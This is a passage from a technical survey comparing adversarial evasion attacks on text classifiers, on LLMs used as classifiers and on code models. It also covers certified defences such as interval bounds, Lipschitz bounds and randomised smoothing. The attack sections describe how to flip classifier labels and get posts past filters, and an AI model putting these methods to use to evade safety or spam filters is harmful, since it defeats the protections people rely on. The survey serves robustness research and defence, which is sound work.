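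*Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data* replaces the yes-or-no condition with a ratio γ. Whatever replacements the attacker has already made, the gains from making any further ones separately must add up to at least γ times the gain from making them together. The earlier proof then works with γ/m in place of 1/m, and greedy search achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best rise. A ratio of 1 gives the usual 63%, 0.5 gives 39%, and 0.1 gives under 10%. In the "hardly poor" example the ratio is 0, so there is no guarantee. The paper derives lower bounds on γ from how smooth the classifier is and how close it is to concave.

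Forcing an LSTM's weights to be positive, to satisfy the stricter theory, lowered its accuracy from 96.0% to 88.7% on records of computer intrusions, but only from 93.2% to 93.0% on health records. The constrained models were also easier to attack. With a gradient-based shortlist of ten candidates, the paper's own attack needed an average of 1.01 changes instead of 1.52 on the intrusion data, and 1.47 instead of 1.82 on the health records.

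However, these results barely test the approximation guarantee, because a greedy search that tried every candidate needed an average of 1.00 changes against both the ordinary and the constrained models. When one change is enough, the first greedy step is already an exhaustive search, whether or not returns diminish. The experiments do show a weakness in Lei and colleagues' method, which changes several features at once. With ten candidates per round, it made an average of 6.35 changes to health records when a single change would have worked.

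*Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* (2022) also bounds the ratio from below. Its attack chooses which feature to change next partly by how much earlier trials on that feature gained. *Toward Trustworthy AI* (2026) lists uses of submodularity outside text, such as planning which false data to inject into a system to increase its errors.

An approximation guarantee can also help a defender. If greedy search achieves at least 63% of the best rise, the best rise is at most 1.58 times the greedy one. Suppose a label needs a rise of 0.6 to flip and greedy search finds only 0.35. The best possible rise is then at most 0.55, which certifies that no permitted set of replacements can flip the label. Bao, Han and colleagues (2022) report that greedy exploration can certify classifiers of categorical data under a mild smoothness condition. The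 certificate depends on the proven ratio, though. With γ = 0.5, the same greedy result allows a best rise of up to 0.89, which could flip the label.

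## Sentiment and entailment models: search algorithms compared on equal terms

In the tests by Liu and colleagues, greedy search without a guarantee came within 3 percentage points of a more thorough local search. Yoo and colleagues had already studied on a larger scale how much a better search algorithm adds when everything else stays the same. Some earlier comparisons had also kept the edit space fixed but covered only a few algorithms. Others let the edit space vary. TextFooler's developers, for instance, compared their attack with an older genetic algorithm that used a different filter for acceptable edited texts.

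Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT and an LSTM on three datasets: Yelp reviews, film reviews of a sentence or two, and SNLI, an entailment dataset. In SNLI, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. (They tested only BERT on SNLI.) Every algorithm worked on the same 500 or 1,000 texts per dataset, in three edit spaces:

- **Embedding neighbours.** The substitutes are words with similar numerical vectors. Both the two words and the two whole texts must score at least 0.9 for similarity.
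- **WordNet.** The substitutes are synonyms from a dictionary database, and the whole texts must score at least 0.9.
- **HowNet.** The substitutes come from a database that breaks words down into basic units of meaning. The whole texts must again score at least 0.9, but there is no threshold for the words.

In all three, a substitute must have the same part of speech as the word it replaces, common function words stay fixed, and each word can change only once. The algorithms rank texts by 1 − p, where p is the classifier's probability for the correct label, so they need the classifier's probabilities and not just its labels.

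### How the algorithms search

Greedy search tests every substitute for every word before each replacement, and beam search does the same for each text it keeps. Yoo and colleagues took beam search from HotFlip, a white-box attack published in 2018 that can change single characters. A white-box attack can use the gradient to estimate the effects of all replacements at once, as Roth and colleagues explain, but a black-box attack has to query the classifier about each one.

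Word-importance ranking saves queries by fixing the order of the words in advance:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how much the score changes.
2. Take the word with the largest effect, test its substitutes, and keep the best one.
3. Go on to the next word in the ranking until the label changes or the words run out.

Suppose the ranking for the toy review "Brilliant cast, gripping story" puts "brilliant" first and "gripping" second. The search makes four queries to rank the words and two for each replacement, so it reaches "Bright cast, absorbing story" in eight. Greedy search needs 14 to reach the same text.

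Other versions replace each word with an "unknown" symbol instead of deleting it, or use the gradient, which requires white-box access. A version called PWWS also factors in the effect of each word's best substitute. This avoids prioritizing an influential word that has no useful substitute, but it requires testing every substitute before replacing any word. Yoo and colleagues also tried a random order as a baseline.

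The genetic algorithm works on a population of 60 edited texts:

1. Make 60 copies of the original. In each, choose a word at random and replace it with its best substitute.
2. Keep the highest-scoring text. Fill the other 59 places with "children", each of which takes every word at random from one of two parents. Texts with higher scores are more likely to become parents.
3. In each child, choose another word at random and replace it with its best substitute.
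4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a label changes, for at most 20 generations.

Particle swarm optimisation also moves 60 texts through the edit space for at most 20 rounds. The program records the best version so far of each text and the best version across all texts. In each round, it mixes words from these two versions into each text. It also tests every possible one-word replacement and draws one at random.

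Mixing can bring back an original word, so the genetic and particle swarm algorithms can undo an edit, which greedy and beam search never do. Mixing can also produce a text that breaks the constraints. The original programs didn't check for this, so Yoo and colleagues added a check to keep the edit space the same for every algorithm.

The table shows how the number of queries grows for a text of W words with T substitutes each, where b is the beam width, p the population and g the number of rounds. The last column gives upper limits for the earlier example of 100 words with 10 substitutes each, assuming a beam width of 8 and the population and rounds above.

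| Algorithm | Growth in queries | Upper limit for the 100-word text |
|---|---|---|
| Word-importance ranking | W × T | 1,100 |
| Genetic algorithm | g × p × T | about 12,000 |
| Greedy search | W² × T | 50,500 |
| Beam search | b × W² × T | 397,000 |
| Particle swarm | g × p × W × T | about 1,200,000 |

Actual searches usually cost far less, because they stop at the first success and the constraints rule out many substitutes.

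### The edit space matters more than the algorithm

These are the success rates against BERT on Yelp reviews, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets.

| Algorithm | Embedding neighbours | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.9% (61) | 53.9% (118) | 72.3% (279) |
| Importance ranking by deletion | 33.7% (189) | 54.3% (238) | 91.9% (364) |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% (5,098) | 62.1% (8,257) | 89.3% (11,015) |
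| Greedy search | 39.5% (810) | 63.2% (1,480) | 93.2% (3,668) |
| Beam search, width 8 | 42.7% (5,546) | 67.3% (9,674) | 95.6% (19,810) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 74.9% (28,971) | 96.6% (62,346) |

With embedding neighbours, going from greedy search to particle swarm raises the success rate by 7.7 percentage points and takes 25 times as many queries. Switching greedy search from embedding neighbours to HowNet substitutes raises it by 53.7 points. Replacing words in random order with HowNet substitutes succeeds more often than the best algorithm does with embedding neighbours, and takes about a seventieth of the queries. The other datasets show the same pattern. On SNLI, the switch raises greedy search's success rate from 19.8% to 87.3%.

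BERT dates from 2018, so the percentages themselves are now mainly of historical interest.

Across all 15 combinations of model, dataset and edit space, particle swarm's success rate was on average only 1.2 points higher than beam search's with a width of 8. Nearly all of this lead came from Yelp, where it averaged 2.8 points, compared with 0.1 on the two datasets of short texts. Despite its complexity, the genetic algorithm beat the same beam search in only one of the 15 combinations, and it used more queries in 11.

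The algorithm with the highest success rate does not change the fewest words. Yoo and colleagues compared the edits on texts that every algorithm had caused the model to misclassify. On Yelp, with substitutes drawn from embedding neighbours, beam search changed 3.2% of the words in BERT's input, greedy search 3.4% and particle swarm 6.6%. None of these algorithms is guaranteed to find the smallest possible change, so beam search's 3.2% is only an upper bound on the minimum.

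### What a failed search leaves open

With WordNet substitutes, particle swarm flipped 74.9% of the Yelp reviews and greedy search flipped 63.2%. At least 11.7% of the reviews therefore had an adversarial example that greedy search missed, which is almost a third of its failures. Running greedy search alone would not have revealed this. Particle swarm has no completeness guarantee either, so some of the 25.1% of reviews it failed to flip may also have adversarial examples.

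On SNLI with embedding neighbours, all ten versions that Yoo and colleagues tested had success rates between 18.3% and 20.1%. This agreement is better evidence that few adversarial examples remained to be found, although different heuristics can miss the same ones. Successful greedy attacks there took only seven queries on average, so many of these edit spaces may be small enough to check completely, which would show whether the attacks missed any examples for those texts.

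### How a query budget changes the ranking

When Yoo and colleagues limited the number of queries on Yelp and film reviews, word-importance ranking performed best with small query budgets. Greedy and beam search overtook it as the budget grew, and the genetic and particle swarm algorithms lagged behind. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two, and importance ranking for longer texts or when time is short.

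Ranking words by deletion takes one query per word before the first replacement, so an attacker with 100 queries would run out before editing a 150-word review. Random order does better in such cases because it starts replacing words immediately. At all but the smallest query budgets, ranking the words was worth the extra queries.

More recent experiments show similar reversals. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks that use probabilities, at equal query budgets, against BERT on film reviews. With 50 queries, TextBugger, which changes characters as well as words, succeeded on 32.6% of texts and TextFooler on 13.7%. With 150 queries, TextFooler led by 73.2% to 63.3%.

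### What BeamAttack changed

*BeamAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and Wu, 2023) combines beam search with importance ranking. The attack goes through the words in order of importance and tries each word's substitutes on every text in the beam. It visits each word once, so the number of queries grows with W instead of W². At each step, it chooses the new beam from both the previous texts and the new ones, so it can leave a word unchanged if none of its substitutes helps.

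The attack also draws substitutes from two sources, word vectors and BERT's own predictions of which words fit the context. Zhu and colleagues tested the two changes separately against BERT on film reviews:

| Change | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Beam width 1, word vectors only | 89.0% | 101 |
| Beam width 10, word vectors only | 92.6% | 516 |
| Both sources, apparently with width 1 | 95.3% | 140 |

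The extra substitutes added 6.3 points with about 40 more queries, while the wider beam added 3.6 points with about 415 more. Here too, enlarging the edit space helped more than improving the search.

Yoo and colleagues' beam search, with a width of 8 and embedding neighbours, succeeded on only 21.8% of film reviews against BERT. The gap between that and Zhu and colleagues' 92.6% is weak evidence about the two algorithms, because Zhu and colleagues required a text similarity of only 0.5. Their main comparison with earlier attacks, in which BeamAttack reached 97.9%, also varies both the search and the source of substitutes.

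The extended version of BeamAttack by Fazla and colleagues can also delete words, and it uses much wider beams. Against one adversarially trained classifier, it kept 60 texts at each step and tried 80 replacements for each, producing up to 4,800 new texts. On propaganda detection, an earlier attack, BERT-ATTACK, had flipped this classifier's decision on 32% of texts, while the extended BeamAttack flipped 97%. Anyone relying on the earlier result would have badly overestimated the classifier's robustness, though some of the extra flips may be invalid because the extended attack often changed the meaning of texts elsewhere.

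Such wide beams lose much of beam search's efficiency. Against BERT on rumour detection, the attack used roughly twice as many queries as a genetic algorithm. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) reports that BeamAttack needed more queries than a limited budget allowed, even with reduced settings. That comparison adapted BERT-ATTACK to the budget but made no equivalent change to BeamAttack, which might have done better with more tuning.

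### When the classifier returns only a label

Without probabilities, an attacker cannot calculate 1 − p, so label-only attacks often start by replacing random words with synonyms until the label changes. This usually leaves a heavily edited text, so they then look for a less edited one that still gets the wrong label.

In Guo and colleagues' experiments, this random start alone changed the classifier's label for 90.7% of film reviews within 50 queries, compared with 13.7% for TextFooler, even though TextFooler had access to the classifier's probabilities. Part of the gap probably comes from looser constraints, since the random start filters substitutes only by part of speech. All five label-only attacks in the comparison used the same start, so they had the same success rate and differed only in how much they could improve the text afterwards.

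Guo and colleagues' own method, LBA, improves the text by random sampling. It repeatedly picks a word that was changed to make the starting text and proposes a random synonym. A local program scores the proposal for similarity, fluency and the share of changed words, and gives extra weight to positions that have often appeared in successful texts. The attack queries the classifier only if the proposal passes a partly random test. After each success, it also tries to restore original words.

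With 50 queries per film review, LBA changed 14.0% of the words in its successful attacks, compared with 21.6% to 31.0% for the other label-only attacks. However, volunteers who read a sample of texts made with 100 queries gave the original label only 70.4% of the time.

Guo and colleagues point to the convergence theory of Metropolis–Hastings sampling, the method that inspired LBA. That theory describes long-run behavior and doesn't guarantee anything about the best text found after 50 queries. LBA also edits only the words that the random start changed, so it can miss a smaller change to other words that would also evade the classifier.

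### Language models as classifiers

The same attacks work on language models that classify text in response to a prompt. With 50 queries per film review, the random start that all the attacks share flipped 89.6% of labels from LLaMA 2, 96.6% from Vicuna and 71.7% from a small version of GPT-4o. LBA then reduced the share of changed words for the GPT-4o model to 19.8%, while the other attacks left it above 31%.

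When a language model doesn't expose its label probabilities, an attacker can also prompt it for its confidence and use that instead. In *Confidence Elicitation*, Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) prompted models for several guesses at the label, then for a confidence level for each guess, from "Highest" to "Lowest". They converted the answers into a probability for each label and used it to guide a greedy search over at most five randomly chosen words.

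In one example, LLaMA 3 correctly labelled a film review as positive. Replacing "refreshingly" with "blithely" left the label unchanged but raised the estimated probability of a negative label from 0.13 to 0.33. Replacing "look" with "heed" then raised it to 0.78 and flipped the label. An attacker who saw only labels could not have told that the first replacement helped.

On LLaMA-3-8B, the attack flipped 19.7% of the correct labels for film-review sentences, compared with 9.7% for the best label-only attack in the test. On news topics, the rates were 30.7% and 26.7%. These rates are much lower than Guo and colleagues', but Formento and colleagues allowed few replacements and required a similarity of at least 0.84. When their attack succeeded on film-review sentences, it took 26 queries on average, compared with 83 for the best label-only attack. Over all attempts, however, it used more queries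 on average, 22 compared with 11.

The attack can work even when the estimated probabilities are not very accurate. On a set of yes-or-no questions, LLaMA 3's stated confidence was only slightly better than chance at separating the two answers, yet the attack flipped 45.7% of its correct answers, the highest rate of the three datasets. The model got only about 60% of these questions right before the attack, so many of its correct answers were probably easy to change.

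Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, ran the search on a small substitute model instead of the target. They used the target to label 50 texts, sorted the texts and labels into three groups, and trained the substitute to predict the group. They then used importance ranking and greedy replacement on the substitute to push each text towards the most distant group, and sent only the finished candidates to the target.

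| Target | Dataset | One candidate | Five candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Emotions in tweets | 40.8% | 63.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | Emotions in tweets | 50.3% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o | Film reviews, five grades | 32.0% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | Film reviews, five grades | 50.8% | 80.7% |

The reported counts of one and five queries leave out the 50 used to label the training texts. Those 50 add little per text if the attacker has thousands of texts to disguise, but they make up most of the total if there are only a few. The definition of success is also generous, because any change of label counts, even from "negative" to "very negative" for a review or from "joy" to "happy" for a tweet. An attacker trying to get a harmful post past a filter would need a particular label, which is a harder goal.

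## Proving that no permitted edit changes the label

In Yoo and colleagues' tests, even the best search could not show whether the texts it failed to flip had adversarial examples. When there are too many permitted texts to check, researchers can instead analyse the network's arithmetic and try to prove that no permitted text moves its output far enough to change the label. A successful proof gives a certificate for the original text. Failure doesn't show that the text is vulnerable, because these proofs rely on cautious estimates and often fail on safe texts.

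*Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (La Malfa, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses both search and proof. The maximal safe radius of a text is the distance from its word vectors to the nearest point where the label changes, when only the vectors of chosen words may change. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, so the paper computes upper and lower bounds. Any text with a different label gives an upper bound, since the safe radius can't exceed the distance to that text. A proof that the label stays the same everywhere within some distance gives a lower bound, and A* search can use this kind of bound as a heuristic.

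### The upper bound: tree search

To find texts that change the label, La Malfa and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. Each node in the tree is a set of words to replace: one word at the first level, two at the second, and so on. The program repeats four steps:

1. **Select** the most promising node.
2. **Expand** it by adding a child node for each further word that could change.
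3. **Simulate** by trying 1,000 random substitutions at each new node and recording the largest fall in the classifier's confidence.
4. **Backpropagate** by passing the result up to every node on the path to the root.

The most promising node v is the one with the highest value of

Q(v)/N(v) + α√(2 ln N(v′)/N(v))

where Q(v) is the fall in confidence credited to the node, N(v) is its number of visits, v′ is its parent, and α is 0.5. The first term favours nodes that have worked well and the second favours nodes with few visits. Suppose the parent has had 100 visits. A node with 50 visits and an average fall of 0.5 scores 0.71, while one with 10 visits and an average fall of 0.3 scores 0.78, so the program tries the second one next.

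The substitutes come from the 1,000 or 10,000 words with the nearest vectors. A filter removes those with an unsuitable part of speech but does not check meaning. In the review "this is art paying homage to art", replacing "art" with "graffiti" changed the label from positive to negative. Another successful attack replaced "horrible" with "gratifying" and "horribly" with "decently".

In theory, the chance that this search picks a suboptimal substitution tends to zero as the number of simulations grows. A run with a fixed number of simulations has no completeness guarantee.

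### The lower bound: straight lines

The proof has to cover every point within a given distance of the text's embedding, including points that match no word. La Malfa and colleagues adapt two existing tools, CNN-Cert for convolutional networks and POPQORN for LSTMs. Most of a network's arithmetic is weighted sums, which are easy to bound, but the activation functions are harder because they are nonlinear.

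The tools bound each nonlinear function in the network between two straight lines. For example, if the input x to a ReLU function is between −1 and 1, the output (x or 0, whichever is higher) always lies between x/2 and (x + 1)/2. Weighted sums of straight lines are still straight lines, so the tools can carry these bounds through the network to get a simple formula that the original label's lead over each other label can't fall below. If these minimum leads are positive across the whole region, no input in it gets a different label. The lower bound is the largest distance at which this proof works.

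The table shows averages over 100 texts from each of four datasets, with one word replaced at a time. IMDB and SST contain film reviews, and the other two contain news. All four rows use the same type of 50-number word vectors. The bounds are fractions of the greatest possible distance between two word vectors.

| Dataset | Lower bound | Words with a successful substitution | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
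| IMDB | 0.018 | 5.1% | 0.951 |
| AG News | 0.005 | 10.8% | 0.898 |
| SST | 0.007 | 37.4% | 0.646 |
| NEWS | 0.001 | 34.0% | 0.679 |

Much of the large gap between the lower and upper bounds comes from how La Malfa and colleagues count failed searches. When the search found no successful substitute for a word, they set that word's upper bound to the maximum, 1. In every row, the average upper bound is within 0.02 of what these failures alone would produce. The figures imply that successful substitutes were only about 0.05 away, which is roughly ten times the lower bound on AG News and SST.

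The remaining gap could exist because the search missed closer substitutes, the straight-line bounds are too loose, or the nearest point where the label changes does not correspond to a word. A lower bound of 0.007 may also be too small to be useful, since the region it covers might contain no other word.

Smaller word vectors gave much better certificates. On SST, the average lower bound rose from 0.002 with 100 numbers per word to 0.278 with five, while accuracy fell from 81.8% to 75.0%. With ten numbers per word, the lower bound for some IMDB reviews exceeded the greatest possible distance, which proves that replacing a single word with any other word in the vocabulary can't change the label.

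### Interval bounds for every combination of synonyms

A simpler method, interval bound propagation, records only the lowest and highest value that each number in the network can take. Suppose a classifier gives each word a score and labels a text positive if the total is above 0. In a three-word review, the first word or its substitutes can contribute anything in [1.0, 1.4], the second anything in [−0.2, 0.3] and the third anything in [0.1, 0.5]. The total can't fall below

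1.0 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9

so the label is always positive. If each word has eight substitutes, this one sum certifies all 729 texts.

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) applied this to neural networks. For each word, the program finds the lowest and highest number at each position across the vectors of the word and its substitutes. These ranges form a box that contains all those vectors. To find the highest output of a weighted sum, the program uses the highest inputs where the weights are positive and the lowest where they are negative. For an activation function that never decreases, it applies the function to both ends of the interval. It continues in this way to the final score.

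The attacker may replace every word at once, choosing from up to eight neighbours for each, so the median IMDB review has 10^31 variants. The table shows results for a convolutional network on 1,000 reviews. Certified accuracy is the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds.

| Training | Accuracy under a genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
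| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly substituted words | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| To minimise the worst case allowed by the intervals | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true share of reviews that survive every permitted substitution lies between the values in the two columns. Those values differ by less than one percentage point for the last network and by 35 points for the second.

Training against the intervals took two to four times as long per pass through the data and reduced accuracy on unedited reviews from 89% to 81%. But certifying the 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack took more than three hours.

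Jia and colleagues also considered a much simpler defence, giving neighbouring words the same vector. This fails because neighbours have neighbours of their own, so 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary would share one vector, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### When the attacker can make only a few edits

If an attacker can make only three typos, boxes around every character are much too large, because they also cover a text in which every character is wrong. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) uses a tighter shape. The method takes each text with a single typo and moves its vectors three times as far from the original. Any text with three typos is the average of three of these points, so it lies inside the shape that has them as corners. The method runs the corners through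 the first layer, then uses intervals to bound the outputs of the later layers.

The test used SST sentences, with up to three characters changed to a neighbouring key. One sentence had 1,436,026 variants, which was still few enough to check them all. A network trained on adversarial examples from the HotFlip attack kept 74.9% accuracy against that attack. Checking every variant reduced this to 25.8%, so for about half the test sentences HotFlip had failed to find an adversarial example that existed. The network trained on the interval bounds scored 73.1% on both tests, but its accuracy on unedited sentences was lower, at 74.2% instead of 79.0%.

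### Why the bounds loosen in deep networks

For the three-word sum, the interval bound is exact because the attacker can choose the worst option for each word. Deeper networks combine quantities that depend on the same words, and interval bounds do not account for that dependence.

Suppose x and y can each be anything from −1 to 1. One layer computes their sum s and difference d, each between −2 and 2. The next layer computes (s + d)/2, which is x again. But the interval calculation allows s and d to both be 2 at once, so it gives a range of −2 to 2, twice the true range. The range for y doubles in the same way. After ten such pairs of layers, the interval is 1,024 times too wide, even though x is unchanged.

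The straight-line method would handle this example exactly, because it keeps each quantity as a formula in x and y. It loses precision only at the bends, but real networks have many of them, and the errors at one layer widen the input ranges at the next.

Training can keep the intervals narrow in shallow networks. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues tested networks with only a few layers. Jia and colleagues certified 74.2% of reviews for the convolutional network and 63.0% for an LSTM, possibly because errors build up along the LSTM's long chain of steps. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried interval bounds on BERT but could not report a result, because the bounds grew exponentially with depth until they were useless.

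### Insertions and deletions

Interval methods match each position in the edited text with the same position in the original, so they don't handle edits that change the length. The Levenshtein distance includes these edits, since it is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another.

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, certify against such edits at the level of characters. They calculate a number G, called a Lipschitz constant, such that one edit can never change the gap between two labels' scores by more than G. The label is then safe for at least

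⌊gap / G⌋

edits, where the brackets mean rounding down. If the smallest gap between the predicted label and any other is 2.7 and G is 1, no two edits can change the label.

The method finds G by multiplying three limits: how far one edit can move the sequence of character vectors, how much each layer can magnify a change, and how strongly the final weights convert that change into a gap between labels. It measures changes inside the network with a version of edit distance for sequences of vectors. Replacing a vector adds the distance between the old and new vectors to the total, and inserting or deleting a vector adds its length. During training, the method divides each layer's output by that layer's limit, which keeps G at 1 or below.

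On AG News, the best classifier correctly labeled 74.8% of unedited texts. Its certified accuracy was 38.8% for one edit and 13.9% for two. An exhaustive check of all single edits, up to 85,686 per text, showed that the true figure for one edit was 62.1%, so the certification method failed to certify more than a third of the texts that were safe. The method took about a hundredth of a second per text, while the exhaustive check took 29 seconds. An exhaustive check was too slow for two edits, so the true figure is known only to be between 13.9% and the 46.5% that survived an attack.

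Longer texts were generally easier to certify, probably because one character matters less in them. With the best settings for two edits, certified accuracy was 1.8% on the short SST-2 sentences and 75.3% on fake-news articles, though the researchers tested only 50 articles.

These classifiers had a single convolutional layer. An ordinary RoBERTa model, a relative of BERT, gets 94.8% on AG News. Extending the method to such models is hard because their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant and their tokenizers group characters into tokens, so one typo can change several tokens. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on this family of networks, still describes the work as a first step for text.

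### Certificates from random deletion

Randomised smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and returns the most common label. It works for models of any size because it doesn't analyse the network's arithmetic. The certificate applies to the vote and not to the model itself, so a tester can't certify an existing classifier this way without replacing its output with the vote.

*RS-Del* (2023) introduced a version that deletes parts of the input at random, which covers insertions and deletions as well as replacements. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, extended it to text with more than two labels. Each copy loses each word with probability p. Suppose an attacker has replaced r words. If the random deletion happens to remove all of them, the rest of the text is the same as it would have been without the attack. This happens with probability pʳ, so at most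 a share 1 − pʳ of the votes can change. The leading label can lose that share and the runner-up can gain it, which means the label is safe if

lead > 2(1 − pʳ)

The same condition covers any mixture of insertions, deletions and replacements. If p is 0.9 and the leading label has 95% of the votes against 3% for the runner-up, its lead is 0.92 and the certificate covers five edits. Even a unanimous vote would cover only six. To certify more edits, the procedure has to delete more words, so the model has to recognise the topic or sentiment from fewer words.

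Huang, Marchant and colleagues trained RoBERTa on texts with words deleted. For each dataset, the table shows the best of the three deletion rates they tried.

| Dataset | Average words | Deletion rate | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | Median certified edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| IMDB reviews | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
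| SpamAssassin emails | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| LUN, unreliable news | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| SatNews, unreliable news | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

The median number of certified edits for spam is the highest possible at that deletion rate, so at least half of the emails reached the limit. Film reviews of similar length had much lower accuracy and far fewer certified edits. Sentiment can depend on a single word such as "not", which the procedure usually deletes.

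A fixed deletion rate suits some text lengths better than others. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, delete a larger share of longer texts, which raised the average number of certified edits by more than 50% with little loss of accuracy. They also report that the median certificate covers up to 10^30 times as many texts, which is equivalent to only about five more edits. In the earlier spam results, six edits correspond to about 10^39 texts, so each extra edit multiplies the number of texts by more than a million.

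Smoothing also works with large language models, but the guarantee still depends on the type of edit. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies these models against a limited number of word replacements, so a text with even one inserted word falls outside its guarantee.

### Deterministic and probabilistic proofs

The interval, straight-line and Lipschitz certificates are deterministic, so if the calculation is correct, no text in the stated set can change the label. A smoothing certificate is probabilistic because the program estimates the votes from a sample. Huang, Marchant and colleagues used 1,000 copies of each text to choose the label and another 4,000 to get 95% confidence, which leaves a 5% chance that an unlucky sample produces a false certificate.

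Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, offer a weaker guarantee that takes less computation. They replace the full certificate with a quick test that approves a text if the model is confident enough about one randomly altered copy. To set the confidence threshold, they run the full certificate on a few hundred typical texts. The guarantee is that, on average over future texts, the chance that the test approves a text whose label an attacker has changed is at most 5%.

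The table compares certified accuracy on AG News. The first row counts character edits of any kind, and the other two count inserted tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Method | Guarantee | No edits | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abad Rocamora and colleagues, one-layer network | Deterministic | 74.8% | 38.8% | 13.9% | – | – |
| Smoothed RoBERTa | Probabilistic, for each text | 91.0% | 84.7% | 75.2% | 60.3% | 14.5% |
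| Quick test by Zargarbashi and colleagues | On average over texts | 92.0% | 66.3% | 43.6% | 23.5% | 4.5% |

The quick test reduces certification from about 2,000 runs of the model to one, though choosing the label still takes about 50. Far fewer texts pass the test once edits are allowed. The error rate for a rare kind of text can be well above 5%, and the guarantee assumes that the attacker doesn't control which texts arrive. That assumption is reasonable for auditing a dataset but doubtful for a spam filter, because spammers choose what to send.

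### Nonsense inside the set, paraphrases outside it

A certificate covers every text in a formally defined set, including texts nobody would write. If the set allows any two edits to a film review, the certificate must cover inserting two random words as well as making two sensible changes. Certified classifiers lose accuracy on ordinary text partly because their labels must stay the same under small changes that sometimes matter.

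Some of those changes reverse the meaning. If a classifier correctly labels "I did not like it" as negative and has a certificate for one word edit, it must also label "I did like it" as negative, which is wrong. The certificate proves only that the label stays the same, whether or not it is still correct. Huang, Marchant and colleagues acknowledge that a few edits can change the meaning in tasks such as sentiment analysis, and Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues call edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

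Attackers can also make more edits than the certificate covers. When Huang, Marchant and colleagues ran TextFooler on IMDB reviews without limiting it to the certified number of edits, the smoothed classifier's accuracy fell from 87.9% to 54.0%, while the ordinary classifier's fell from 94.8% to 8.0%. Smoothing helped a great deal, but no proof guarantees this extra robustness.

Paraphrases easily exceed the number of edits a certificate covers. Turning "the plot bored me" into "I found the story dull" takes five word edits, while the median IMDB certificate covers two.

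## Source code: edits guaranteed to preserve what a program does

A programming language has exact rules for what each instruction does, so it is possible to prove that certain edits leave a program's behaviour unchanged. A validity guarantee can therefore cover the behaviour itself, not just a proxy constraint as with English text, whose meaning no program can reliably check.

Some models label source code, for example by flagging functions that contain security flaws. Researchers also test models by hiding a function's name and asking them to predict it from the rest of the code. In both cases, the label shouldn't change if an edit preserves what the code does.

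### Renaming a variable and adding an unused one

This invented Java function counts the marks of 50 or more in a list:

```java
int count(int[] marks) {
    int passed = 0;
    for (int m : marks)
        if (m >= 50) passed++;
    return passed;
}
```

An attacker renames `passed` to `zebra` throughout and adds a variable, `spare`, that the function never uses:

```java
int count(int[] marks) {
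    int spare = 7;
    int zebra = 0;
    for (int m : marks)
        if (m >= 50) zebra++;
    return zebra;
}
```

For the marks 40, 60 and 75, both versions return 2. We can prove that they agree on every list by comparing their states, meaning the values of all the variables and the position in the code. Two states match if they differ only in the new name and the extra variable. Once the second version has set `spare`, its state matches the first's. From then on, the second version reads or changes `zebra` exactly where the first reads or changes `passed`, and nothing reads `spare`. The states therefore still match after every step, so the functions return the same number.

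Cohen (2016), in *Renaming Global Variables in C Mechanically Proved Correct*, used this kind of argument for global variables, which every function in a program can use, and checked each step of the proof with a proof assistant. *Technical Report* (2026) proves that renaming is sound in a formal model of Java, by induction over a program's expressions and statements.

### What can break the proof

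A new name can clash with one already in use, which programmers call name capture. Cohen gives this example in C:

```c
int x;
int f(int y) { return y + x; }
```

If a function `f(y)` returns `x + y` and the global variable `x` is 10, then `f(3)` returns 13. Renaming `x` to `y` turns the sum into `y + y`, and `f(3)` returns 6, because the function's own `y` hides the global one. Cohen's renaming program detects such clashes and stops. It also rejects some safe renamings, because it treats every local variable as if it existed throughout its function.

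Renaming can also break code that looks up names while the program is running. In Python, `eval("passed + 1")` looks for a variable called `passed`, so it fails after the renaming. Python callers can also pass arguments by name, so renaming a parameter can break code elsewhere. Cohen's proof depends on the assumption that no outside library uses either the old name or the new one.

Adding an unused variable preserves what a program does only if the variable's name is new and computing its starting value has no side effects, such as writing to a file. Even then, Go will not compile a function that has an unused local variable. In C, the rules don't define what happens when a program writes past the end of an array, so an extra variable can change which data the program overwrites. This matters for tests of vulnerability detectors, because many security flaws are of this kind. *Beyond True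 or False* (2026) used small self-contained programs for such a test and left the lines that caused each flaw unchanged, because automated edits to real software could alter the flaw.

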